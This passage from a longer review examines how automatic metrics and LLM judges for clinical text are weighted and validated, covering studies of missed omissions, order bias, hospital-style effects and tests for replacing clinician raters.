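The metric calculates an F1 score for each variable and takes a weighted average. There are three variables at patient level, five when vessels are included, and six when segments are included. Each level has its own set of weights, which makes 14 in all. To estimate them, Ye and colleagues used 70 cases from one Beijing hospital. Four radiologists had scored reports by C2RG, a model built for these scans, on how well they located and described plaque and stenosis. Non-negative regression finds the weights that minimise this sum over the cases:

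sum of (radiologists' score − weighted sum of F1 scores)²

No weight may be less than 0. Without that restriction, regression can give a negative weight to a variable that overlaps with another, and a correct value for that variable would then lower the report's score. The formula also has no added constant, so a report with every variable wrong scores 0.

On 30 cases not used for fitting, the metric correlated with the radiologists' average scores at 0.97, with a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 0.99. The next-best metric, FORTE, reached 0.70. FORTE counts keywords, and Ye and colleagues had replaced its lung terms with heart terms. The comparison gave the new metric an advantage, because the 30 test cases came from the same hospital, report-writing model and questionnaire as the 70 used for fitting, and nobody had fitted the rival metrics to the radiologists' scores. The questionnaire also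 asked about the features the new metric extracts.

The metric performed much worse when experts chose the better of two generated reports. It agreed with them on 115 of 160 randomly matched pairs (71.9%, with an interval of about 64% to 78%), while FORTE agreed with them on 51.3% of pairs.

That is a large drop. If two sets of scores follow bell curves, the share of random pairs that they put in the same order is:

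share = 0.5 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

For a correlation of 0.97 the share is 92%. An agreement of 71.9% is what a correlation of about 0.63 would produce.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the vessel-level weights are partly responsible. When two reports differ only at segment level, the metric is less sensitive to the difference than the experts are. But a low segment weight alone does not fully explain a wrong choice, because even a tiny weight puts the better report ahead if the two tie on everything else. The explanation works if the fitted segment weight is exactly 0, which non-negative regression allows, or if a small difference between vessels outweighs a larger one between segments. The next table shows the second possibility with invented scores.

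| Report | Vessel score | Segment score | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

A radiologist who cares about the exact location would choose Q, but the metric with heavy vessel weights ranks P first. Experts may also have considered qualities not in the questionnaire, or judged close pairs inconsistently.

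Ye and colleagues acknowledge that weights from one hospital may not suit another. At one of the four hospitals, 94% of the reference reports gave no detail below vessel level, so the metric used a different set of weights for most cases there. C2RG scored 0.36 at that hospital and between 0.46 and 0.52 at the others. Some of that gap could come from the weights rather than from worse reports.

### Equal weights or clinical priorities?

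Fitted weights often add less than developers expect. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) proved that under very general conditions equal weights can replace regression weights with almost no loss of accuracy on the original sample, and showed that equal weights are more robust. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that "improper" models, whose weights are not statistically optimal (equal weights are one example), still predict well.

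The main reason is that different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. Suppose k elements have the same variance and every pair of them correlates at ρ. If S is the sum of the weights and Q is the sum of their squares, the correlation between the weighted total and a plain total is:

correlation = S × √(1 + (k − 1) × ρ) ÷ √(k × ((1 − ρ) × Q + ρ × S²))

PSYCHE has 25 elements with weights of 5, 2 and 1, so the sum of the weights (S) is 55 and the sum of their squares (Q) is 175. If the elements correlate with each other at 0.3, the weighted and plain totals correlate at 0.98, and using these weights instead of equal ones would barely change the ranking. If the elements are uncorrelated, the correlation between the totals falls to 0.83 and the weights matter more.

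Equal weights also avoid overfitting, which is a risk when 14 weights are estimated from 70 cases. Ye and colleagues could measure the benefit of fitting by rescoring their 30 test cases with equal weights. If the correlation stayed above 0.9, it would be mostly due to how the metric extracts and compares findings.

The argument for equal weights is weakest for safety errors. Serious safety errors can be rare and unrelated to other errors, which is when the choice of weights changes the ranking. Wainer and Dawes also wrote about predicting an outcome across many cases, whereas a clinic may have to accept or reject a single record. For that decision, it matters that equal weights count a mistake about suicidal ideation the same as one about a work stressor, as in the warehouse worker's record.

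Equal weights are not neutral either, because a topic's influence depends on how many elements the developer divides it into. PSYCHE has ten history elements and five safety elements, so equal weights would give history 40% of the points and safety 20%. Adding five more history elements would reduce safety to 17%, even if nobody had decided that safety mattered less.

Equal weights are the sensible default if the aim is to predict clinicians' overall ratings. A more complicated scheme should replace them only if it predicts those ratings better on new cases. If the score will influence decisions in which some errors do far more harm than others, clinicians' priorities should determine the weights, even if the score then correlates slightly less with the overall ratings.

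### Rules that cap a score

As PSYCHE's rubric showed, a weighted sum cannot guarantee a low score for a record with one dangerous error unless that error's weight is very large. For a record that gets suicidal ideation wrong to score below 0.50, that element would need a weight of more than 50 instead of 5, and it would then dominate every comparison. Capping the score of any record with a dangerous error keeps that score low without changing the scores of other records.

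Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) capped scores when evaluating 12-week health-coaching plans that a language model wrote from fitness-tracker data. They compared plans based on simulations of the user's future health with plans based on past data alone. An LLM judge rated 2,613 pairs of plans on 12 qualities from 1 to 5. It also checked each plan for unsafe advice, invented numbers, factual errors and a missing medical disclaimer. If any of these problems was major, the plan's overall score could not exceed 2.0, even if it would otherwise have been 4.8. The researchers also kept a separate, uncapped score, which is useful because the cap gives many flawed plans the same score.

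Wang and colleagues' panel used a milder rule. An answer that recommends an absolutely contraindicated drug scores 0 on that question, but the 0 is then averaged with the scores on the other questions.

With a cap, one false alarm can sharply lower a safe plan's score. The judge assessed each pair of plans three times, and the most serious flag counted. Suppose a judge detects 70% of major problems on each pass and wrongly flags 2% of safe plans, and its mistakes are independent. Three passes would detect 97% of the problems but also cap about 6% of the safe plans. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so both figures would probably rise less. Anyone using a cap should have clinicians check a sample of flagged and unflagged outputs.

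Clinicians should also decide which errors trigger the cap. In the coaching study, a major flag for a missing disclaimer capped the score at the same level as a major flag for unsafe advice, and not every clinician would agree with that.

The same study calculated totals with equal weights and with priority weights, which favoured understanding and behaviour change. On the published averages, before any cap, the simulation-based plans led by 0.64 points with equal weights and by 0.70 with priority weights. The choice of weights hardly mattered because these plans scored at least as high as the others on all 12 qualities.

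### Testing a set of weights

The developer and a clinical panel should write down the weights and any cap before they see how the systems score. If they plan to fit the weights, they should fix the method in advance and keep the test cases separate, preferably with some from another hospital.

Researchers should then test equal weights and a range of weights that clinicians consider defensible. The panel members' individual votes can supply that range. The clinicians' overall ratings should stay the same throughout, unlike in PSYCHE's first grid.

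An evaluation should report separate results for each group of elements, including the average score, agreement with clinicians' ratings, and the number of outputs affected by the cap. A hospital with different priorities can then calculate its own total, and readers can easily check whether the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose three systems have the following scores.

| System | Safety | Everything else | Total, safety 20% | Total, safety 40% | Total, safety 60% | Total, safety 80% |
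|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

System C ranks last at every weight, so the hospital can reject it without settling the weights. B scores higher than A until safety makes up 60% of the total, and A scores higher beyond that. If every panel member would give safety between 30% and 50%, B ranks first whichever of their weights is used. If their answers range from 50% to 70%, the top system depends on whose weight is used, and the hospital has to choose between A's better safety and B's better performance on everything else.

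## Which clinical errors can a well-correlated metric miss?

A metric can correlate highly with clinicians' ratings and still fail to detect some errors, and no weighting can penalise an error that the metric doesn't detect. Suppose missing information accounts for 10% of the variance in clinicians' ratings of some notes, and unrelated qualities account for the other 90%. A metric that measures those other qualities perfectly but ignores missing information will still correlate with the ratings at √0.9, or about 0.95. Failure to detect missing information is the best-documented weakness of LLM judges. Some judges also overrate accuracy or give high scores to fluent text with little clinical content, and some older metrics produce scores that depend on a hospital's writing style.

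### Replacing a panel with a judge

Pakull and colleagues examined what would change if a German university hospital replaced its expert raters with an LLM judge. They tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data to another company. Their tests covered three formats of judgement.

| Format | Texts | Raters | Expert standard |
|---|---|---|---|
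| Score from 1 to 5 | 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Three or four clinicians | Median score |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 97 summaries of nursing records | At least four | Median score |
| Choice between two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries | Four clinicians | Majority choice |
| Error or no error | 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Two oncologists | A major or critical error that either one flagged |

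For each format, they chose one combination of model and prompt that matched the experts well, and compared its verdicts with the experts':

- The judge put 57.2% of scores in a different category from the experts' consensus. Each score was for one summary on one criterion.
- It picked a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons.
- It missed 10.2% of the major or critical errors in the letters.

The 95% intervals are about 49% to 65%, 27% to 58%, and 5% to 18%.

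The first figure counts a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference. The study's agreement coefficient squares the differences, as weighted kappa does, so small gaps hardly lower it. This helps explain how judges reached agreement of 0.62 to 0.87 on the report summaries even though each had a larger average error than the experts.

Many of the differences were also in the same direction. The table shows how many points the judge's average score was above or below the experts'.

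| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The largest gap was for conciseness, which the judge overrated by 1.31 points on the report summaries. The bias on accuracy is more worrying, because a hospital that required a minimum accuracy score would probably release some summaries that its own experts would reject. The hospital also couldn't apply one correction everywhere, because subtracting half a point from every usefulness score would reduce the error on report summaries but increase it on the nursing scores.

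The 41.7% is 73 of 175 decisions (35 pairs on five criteria). The experts' verdict was a tie in 14 of the 175, and the judge never chose a tie. If the 73 include all 14 ties, the judge picked the opposite winner in 59 of the other 161 decisions, or 37%. The judge differed from the experts on 23% of pairs when asked which summary seemed human-written, and on 54% when asked which was more clinically useful. Agreement among the experts was also much lower on clinical usefulness (0.50 against 0.93), so part of that gap comes from disagreement among the experts rather than from the judge.

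The 10.2% is probably an underestimate. Pakull and colleagues chose the combination that caught the most errors and measured its misses on the same letters, so it would probably miss a larger share of errors in new letters.

No prompt improved all three formats for any model, and prompts that helped with one format often hurt another. Adding the detailed definitions that the hospital used to train its human raters moved every model's scores further from the experts' but helped four of the six models catch more errors.

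### Order and authorship

Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of decisions and the model-written one in 7.4%. The LLM judge chose the human-written summary in 66.3% and the model-written one in 33.7%. Pakull and colleagues conclude that LLM judges favour text written by a model, and cite their reversed-order test as support. In that test, 17% to 34% of choices changed, depending on the model, mostly towards the model-written summary. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, 32% of choices switched towards the model-written summary and 2% towards the human-written one.

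This test is good evidence of order bias but cannot show whether the judge prefers human-written or model-written summaries, because a judge that changes its choice when the order is reversed has picked each summary once. If the human-written summary came first in the starting order, a switch to the model-written one means that the judge picked the first summary both times. MedGemma's accuracy fits that explanation, since it matched the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second.

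The overall shares are better evidence about the effect of authorship, but random mistakes would also push a judge towards an even split. MedGemma's average accuracy over the two orders was 42%, no better than chance. The judges did not share the experts' strong preference for human writing, whether or not they favoured model writing. Ranking summaries with these judges would make the model-written ones look much closer to the human-written ones than the experts thought they were.

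The audit has no English texts for comparison, so it cannot show whether German caused any of these problems. Each format also used different texts, so the discharge summaries may have been harder to judge than the others. All the texts and raters came from one hospital. The judges were models from 2025, and newer or closed models might do better, although European privacy law restricts sending patient records to the companies that run closed ones.

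### Why missing information is hard to detect

Omissions are harder for a judge to detect than false statements, because a missing fact leaves nothing in the note to compare with the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much this matters for AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. The lead author works at Composo, which runs LLM judges commercially.

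The researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They could not use clinicians' notes as the standard, because all 98 they checked differed materially from the transcript of the same consultation. So they listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note until it contained the important ones, and made a copy with a single error. Their main analysis uses 293 copies with a missing fact and 202 with an added or altered one.

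Two language models graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, and the lower grade counted when they disagreed. Without written rules, two models' grades agreed little better than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With written rules, the two models that supplied the final grades reached a kappa of 0.66. About half of the missing facts were graded critical, including an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

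Fox and colleagues then tested eight simple judges, all using the same model. Some checked only whether the note's statements were true, while others also checked for missing information. Each judge gave either a yes/no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and ran either once or eight times. The first test measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the complete note, counting ties as half, so that chance was 0.50. The eight judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed copy had added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it had missing facts.

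In practice, a judge is given one note, with no complete copy to compare it with. The yes-or-no judges that checked for missing information flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. The best scoring judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes. Rewording the prompt or taking more votes mostly changed how often the judges flagged notes, and did little to improve their ability to distinguish incomplete notes from complete ones.

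Physicians may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and false statements. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What restored detection

Judges did better when they had a list of specific facts to look for. The more elaborate of two successful methods has four steps:

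1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second pass removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by severity, which leaves about 38.
3. A model checks whether each fact is in the note.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The other method gives a model one long prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, and enough computing time to follow it. The prompt tells the model to list the facts and then check them.

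| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The methods flagged 40% and 59% of the notes that lacked a critical fact. The separate checks identify the missing fact, while the single prompt gives only a score.

A composite score can hide an omission that the individual checks detected, because an average over all the facts barely changes when one is missing. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. How the program combines the checks therefore affects how many omissions it catches. On a smaller set of notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, while a cut-off on the average of the same checks caught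 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

Both methods still miss most omissions. They do worst when the omitted fact still appears elsewhere in the note, flagging 0 and 4 of 57 such notes respectively. A careful reader could find the fact in those notes, but it was usually under a different heading from where a colleague would look. The separate checks also detected added or altered facts poorly, scoring 0.66 on the paired test, so a developer would need another judge for those errors.

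The alarm rates were different on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission verified by a panel of models. The separate checks flagged 52% of these 87 notes and 22% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed, but a hospital would still have to set a cut-off using its own notes.

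The simple judges were also run with little reasoning. Allowing more reasoning raised one judge's paired score on missing facts from 0.57 to 0.67, and a judge from another model family separated flawed notes from complete ones somewhat better. The gap therefore depends partly on the model and its settings, though it remained in every simple judge tested. Independent clinicians also might not regard all the removed facts as omissions, since a good note can leave out minor details.

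Forms with fixed fields avoid part of this problem because a program can easily detect an empty field. In free-text sections, problem lists and lists of findings, a missing item leaves no empty field to detect.

### Complaints from clinicians

Clinicians' ratings and comments on AI scribe notes can give developers another check on their LLM judges. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) used feedback on a scribe made by their employer, Suki AI. LLM judges that had no access to the feedback counted the defects in 1,446 rated notes. Notes with more defects tended to have slightly lower ratings (correlation −0.15).

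The match was weaker still for particular complaints. The table compares notes whose comment named a defect with other commented notes.

| Complaint | Notes with the complaint | Judge's defect rate in them | Judge's rate in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 62 | 27% of facts | 25% of facts |
| Invented information | 23 | 4.5% of sentences | 8.5% of sentences |
| Text in the wrong section | 105 | 10.9% | 10.2% |
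| Several diagnoses under one heading | 41 | 2.4% | 1.5% |

If both measures were good, the judge should have found more invented information in notes that drew a complaint about it than in notes that didn't. It found about half as much. With only 23 such complaints, chance could easily explain the reversal, but the data also provide no evidence that the judge is accurate.

The comments are a poor count of errors because they are optional. Of the 516 notes with the top rating, 484 had no comments, yet the judges found that top-rated notes were missing about 21% of the facts. A busy clinician may not notice an omission, or may correct it without commenting, so the notes in the last column could also contain many omissions.

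The judges make mistakes too. Clinicians checked the judges' work on 40 notes from a public collection, and a reviewer who could see the judges' verdicts settled the disagreements. Even then, only 57% of the sentences that the judge had flagged as invented really were, and only 21% were according to the clinicians' original labels.

A third explanation is that the judge found the right error but the omission rate did not show how much it mattered. The public notes had about 52 facts each. If the commercial notes were similar, one missing drug dose would raise the omission rate by about 2 percentage points, even if it were the only omission the clinician cared about. The whole difference in the table's first row is about that size.

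The judge's rate is therefore the better measure of how many errors a note contains, since a lack of comments is only weak evidence that a note is correct. But the rate counts every fact equally, so the comments are better evidence of which errors matter to clinicians. Neither measure can validate the other. To validate either one, clinicians would need to check a random sample of notes against the transcripts, including notes that nobody complained about.

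### Fluent text with less clinical content

LLM judges can also disagree with clinicians about which of several methods produces the best text. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, had language models write short descriptions of fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. They tested three sets of instructions:

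- The fullest version gave the model basic details about the patient, statements describing the patient's symptoms and thoughts, and a graph of how these sustain the disorder.
- The middle version left out the graph.
- The shortest gave only basic details, such as age, occupation and type of trauma.

Two doctors and three LLM judges rated 330 descriptions without knowing which instructions had produced them. A separate group of 100 clinicians rated a sample. The table shows the average clarity scores on a scale of 1 to 3.

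| Instructions | Two doctors | Three LLM judges | 100 clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details, statements and graph | 2.89 | 2.74 | 2.68 |
| Details and statements | 2.57 | 2.95 | 2.16 |
| Details only | 2.30 | 2.97 | 1.58 |

Clarity ratings fell sharply among both groups of clinicians but rose among the judges. A developer who relied on the judges would choose the instructions that clinicians liked least. Adding more judges would not have exposed the problem, because the three agreed closely with one another (coefficient of at least 0.95 for each set of instructions).

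The judges may have rated clarity more literally than the clinicians did, since simple prose can be clear and still have little clinical content. The 100 clinicians gave nearly identical average ratings for clarity, relevance and importance (1.58, 1.56 and 1.54 for the shortest instructions), which suggests that they were rating their general impression. They also guessed that a machine had written 78% of the descriptions from the shortest instructions and 15% of those from the fullest, and this suspicion may have lowered their ratings. The judges may therefore have been right about clarity, but their clarity scores were a poor measure of clinical quality.

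The judges' average score for importance fell from 2.83 with the fullest instructions to 2.64 with the shortest, while the doctors' fell much further, from 2.94 to 2.23.

Questions about specific content worked better, but the judges still differed from the doctors. One question was whether the description conveyed the patient's sense of being in danger now, a central part of the theory behind the graph. The doctors found this in 86% of descriptions from the fullest instructions and 19% of those from the shortest, while the judges found it in 84% and 65%. The judges ranked the two sets in the same order as the doctors, but they often credited descriptions from the shortest instructions with content that the doctors rarely found there.

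### A different hospital's style

Metrics that compare a report with a reference can penalise a system for writing differently from the local radiologists. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this, using 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries. Some were full of abbreviations, and the German ones were machine translations with odd wording. GPT-4 rewrote every report in one standard style and then inserted a few errors, so the results resembled reports from an imperfect AI system.

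Banerjee and colleagues scored each flawed report twice, once against the radiologist's original and once against the rewritten version without errors. The clinical content of the two references was meant to be the same, so a good metric should give the same score both times. At all six hospitals, six of the seven metrics gave significantly better scores when the reference matched the flawed report's style. The exception was FineRadScore, which used GPT-4 to compare reports line by line and count the lines that needed correcting.

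Two physicians counted the errors in the flawed reports. The next table gives the lowest and highest Spearman correlations among the six hospitals between metric scores and these counts. A positive value means the metric gave worse scores to reports with more errors.

| Metric | Original reference | Rewritten reference |
|---|---|---|
| FineRadScore | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.78 |
| CheXbert similarity | −0.06 to 0.45 | −0.10 to 0.36 |
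| RadGraph F1 | −0.27 to 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| BERTScore | −0.28 to 0.17 | −0.33 to 0.07 |
| BLEU | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |

A metric's validation at one hospital may not hold at another. With the original references, CheXbert similarity had a correlation of 0.45 in Taiwan and −0.06 in Lebanon, so a developer who tested it only in Taiwan would have thought it moderately useful.

With 40 reports per hospital, chance accounts for some of this variation. The 95% interval for FineRadScore's lowest correlation is about 0.03 to 0.59, and the upper end is close to FineRadScore's highest correlation. The correlations may also be low partly because GPT-4 inserted only a few errors into each report, which left little variation to detect. FineRadScore may also have had an advantage, since GPT-4 both inserted the errors and looked for them.

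The metrics in this test are old, but the method is still useful. A hospital can rewrite its reference reports in another style and see whether the scores change. If they do, a system that imitates the house style could outscore a more accurate one.

### Planting errors on purpose

Unlike a single correlation, tests that deliberately alter a report show which kinds of error a metric responds to. *ReEvalMed* used such tests to expose the weaknesses of RadGraph F1, and *CTest-Metric* did the same for BERTScore.

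Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues planted 11 kinds of defect in the 40 public notes, one at a time. Moving a sentence from the treatment plan into the patient's history left ROUGE-1 unchanged, because it ignores word order. No planted defect lowered the ROUGE-1 score by more than 0.03. The LLM judges designed for each defect found 54% to 100% of the planted examples, with a median of 95%.

A judge's high detection rate means little unless the judge is also tested on unaltered notes. When asked whether any content was in the wrong section, one judge found all 126 misplaced passages but also flagged 28 of the 40 original notes (70%). When asked narrower questions, each about one pair of sections, it flagged between 2% and 26% of the originals, depending on the question. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the original notes had defects of their own.

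Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones. The judges that looked for misplaced text found 87% of the planted examples but only 13% of the sentences that clinicians had marked as misplaced in the same collection. Most of the difference is probably because 32 of the 46 sentences the clinicians marked were in the plan but belonged in the assessment, an error that none of the judges checked for. A developer can first ask clinicians to mark the errors in real outputs, then plant the kinds they find.

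## What evidence is needed before a metric can replace clinicians' ratings?

The evidence needed depends on the decision the metric will support. Most validation studies report how well a metric matches clinicians' ratings on average, which is not enough evidence for any of the three main uses.

| Use of the score | What the evidence has to show | Ratings that clinicians have to supply |
|---|---|---|
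| Ranking systems | The metric and the clinicians rank the systems alike, and the order holds on new cases | Ratings of every system's outputs on the same cases |
| Estimating an error rate | The corrected rate is precise enough for the decision | Ratings of a random sample of the outputs |
| Accepting single outputs | The metric misses very few serious errors and raises a tolerable number of false alarms | Several hundred outputs that contain a serious error |

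Researchers often start with the more general question of whether a judge does about as well as another clinician would. They have three main tests for this, and a weak metric can pass all of them.

### Comparing a jury with pairs of clinicians

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) built MedHELM, a collection of 35 tests for medical language models. Thirteen of the tests require free-text answers. A jury of three language models scores these answers, with each model rating accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5. An answer's final score is the average of the nine ratings.

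To check the jury, 20 clinicians scored 56 of the answers on the same three qualities, with at least two clinicians per answer. The table gives the intraclass correlations (ICCs), with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Answers | Jury and clinicians' average | Pairs of clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 (0.10 to 0.69) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.59) |
| 31 clinical notes | 0.31 (0 to 0.67) | 0.46 (0.20 to 0.95) |
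| 25 answers to health questions | 0.63 (0.15 to 0.83) | 0.52 (0.50 to 0.53) |

Bedi, Cui and colleagues conclude that the jury is a valid substitute for clinician raters. Their sample is too small to support that conclusion, because the jury's true agreement with clinicians could be anywhere from very poor to fairly good. On clinical notes, the more structured of the two outputs, the jury did worse than the clinicians.

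The test is also too easy. BERTScore outscored the clinicians too, reaching 0.44 on the same 56 answers, even though its scores hardly change when someone inserts factual errors into a report.

The jury's ICC with clinicians (0.47) is higher than the clinicians' ICC with each other (0.43), partly because the researchers compared the jury with an average of clinicians, which is easier to match than a single clinician. If two equally reliable clinicians have an ICC of 0.43 with each other, a third should reach about 0.50 against their average, slightly above the jury's 0.47.

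Bedi, Cui and colleagues also put every rater's scores on a common scale before calculating the ICCs. This removes differences in strictness between raters, so a hospital that wants to set a minimum score cannot tell from the ICCs whether the jury is too lenient.

### Replacing one member of a panel

Croxford and colleagues tested whether their 22-second judge could take a physician's place on a panel. They developed it on 160 of their 200 record summaries and tested it on the other 40. Seven physicians had rated the summaries using the PDSQI-9 form, and the judge rated each test summary seven times. The ICC between the physicians' median scores and the judge's was 0.818 (interval 0.772 to 0.854). The researchers then replaced each physician in turn with the judge and recalculated the panel's ICC, which did not change significantly (p > 0.3).

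The ICC of 0.818 measures consistency and ignores constant differences between raters, so the judge's tendency to score a point too high barely affects it. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and counts those differences, was 0.68. The 0.818 is also for the median of seven runs. A hospital that runs the judge once per summary will get noisier scores, but seven runs take about two and a half minutes.

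The replacement test has a different weakness, because one member has little influence on a panel of seven. Suppose seven equally reliable physicians have a joint reliability of 0.87. Replacing one with random numbers lowers it only to 0.79, and replacing one with a judge that follows quality half as closely as a physician does lowers it to 0.83. A study with 40 summaries could easily miss a drop of 0.04, so finding no drop would not prove that there was none.

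A non-inferiority test avoids that mistake. Researchers decide in advance the largest drop they would accept, such as 0.02, and the judge passes only if the whole confidence interval for the drop is below that limit. A small sample widens the interval and so makes the judge more likely to fail, whereas in the ordinary test it makes the judge more likely to pass.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

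*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Calderon, Reichart and Dror, presents a test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether an LLM judge can replace human raters. The test requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 outputs.

1. Set one clinician aside.
2. For each output, check whether the judge or that clinician is closer to the remaining clinicians.
3. Calculate how often the judge is at least as close as the clinician, and how often the clinician is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
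4. The judge wins if a statistical test shows that its share is not behind by more than a fixed margin. The margin allows for the judge's lower cost, and for expert raters it is 20 percentage points.
5. Repeat this for every clinician. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge is closer on 16 of 100 outputs, the clinician is closer on 22, and they tie on 62. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 78% and the clinician's is 84%, a gap of 6 points. The 95% upper limit for that gap is about 16 points, which is low enough for the judge to win, at least before the test's correction for multiple comparisons.

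Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten collections of human ratings. In one, six trained raters scored skin lesions for features that can indicate melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six raters and GPT-4o won against none, although their correlations with the raters were similar (0.73 and 0.67). The models did well on colour but poorly on shape, such as asymmetry. A developer who wants to replace raters on a structured record should therefore test each element separately.

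A useless judge can pass the basic test when errors are rare. Suppose three clinicians agree on all 100 records and find a serious error in three of them. A judge that labels every record acceptable ties with each clinician on 97 records and loses on three, so it is only 3 percentage points behind and passes easily. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which suits most clinical data better.

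*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer test that also handles this case better. The test repeatedly draws a random set of outputs with three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and measures how much agreement falls, using Krippendorff's alpha to correct for chance. With three raters, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If the humans' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the judge included has to stay above 0.56. In the example with three serious errors, the judge that accepts everything lowers agreement from 1 to about 0.49 and fails.

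The newer test also works when different people rate different outputs, which is common when clinicians have little time. Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 language models and 20 collections of ratings, on subjects such as irony, restaurant reviews and photographs. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and collection passed (35%). With each model's best prompt, 95 passed (47%), although picking the best of several prompts on the same data makes passing easier.

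One collection had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human raters, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. About 100 outputs were often enough for a good judge to pass.

Passing a test of whether an automatic judge can replace human raters means little if the raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among the experts who rated InsightFlow's psychotherapy graphs was far below that level, so the test could not justify replacing them.

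### A judge for surgical patients' questions

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compares a judge with physicians on a Mayo Clinic chatbot's answers to 1,285 messages from 112 surgical patients. Two physicians independently classified each answer and discussed any disagreement. The researchers refined the judge's prompt on 132 simulated questions and then left it unchanged. Across four categories of answer, the judge's kappa with the physicians was 0.852.

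The next table combines the four categories into two.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians: correct | 878 | 50 |
| Physicians: incorrect | 35 | 322 |

The judge estimated the chatbot's error rate well, at 28.9% compared with the physicians' 27.8%, because the answers it wrongly passed and wrongly flagged mostly cancelled out. It was less reliable for individual answers, since it passed 35 of the 357 incorrect ones (9.8%). If physicians read only the answers the judge flagged, they would read 372 instead of 1,285, and 35 wrong answers would go unchecked.

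The chatbot and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge may miss the same kinds of errors that the chatbot makes. The published intervals are also too narrow, because each patient sent 11 or 12 messages on average. If the judge's mistakes on one patient's messages had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,285 answers would give only as much information as about 630 independent ones.

The paper concludes that the judge should assist physicians, not replace them, and that an equivalence study should set its margins in advance. It also cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best judge matched human raters on only four of 11 criteria.

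### Correcting an error rate

A hospital can estimate an error rate with a biased judge if clinicians also rate a random sample of the outputs. The method is called prediction-powered inference. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes it as combining a small amount of human-labelled data with a larger amount labelled by a reasonably accurate but possibly biased system. For an error rate, the simplest version is:

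corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (missed errors − false alarms) ÷ sample size

Suppose a judge flags 4% of 2,000 outputs. Clinicians rate a random 200 of them and find eight errors that the judge missed and two false alarms. The correction is (8 − 2) ÷ 200, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 7%.

To find the interval, we score each output in the sample as 1 for a missed error, −1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The scores average 0.03, with a variance of 10/200 − 0.03², or 0.0491. The standard error of the correction is therefore √(0.0491 ÷ 200), or 1.57 points. The judge's own rate has a standard error of 0.44 points. The combined standard error is √(1.57² + 0.44²), or 1.63 points, so the 95% interval is 7% ± 3.2 points, or about 4% to 10%.

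Without the correction, the hospital would report an error rate of 4% with an interval of about 3% to 5%. This interval is narrow but excludes the corrected estimate of 7%. Having the judge score more outputs would narrow it further without correcting for the judge's errors.

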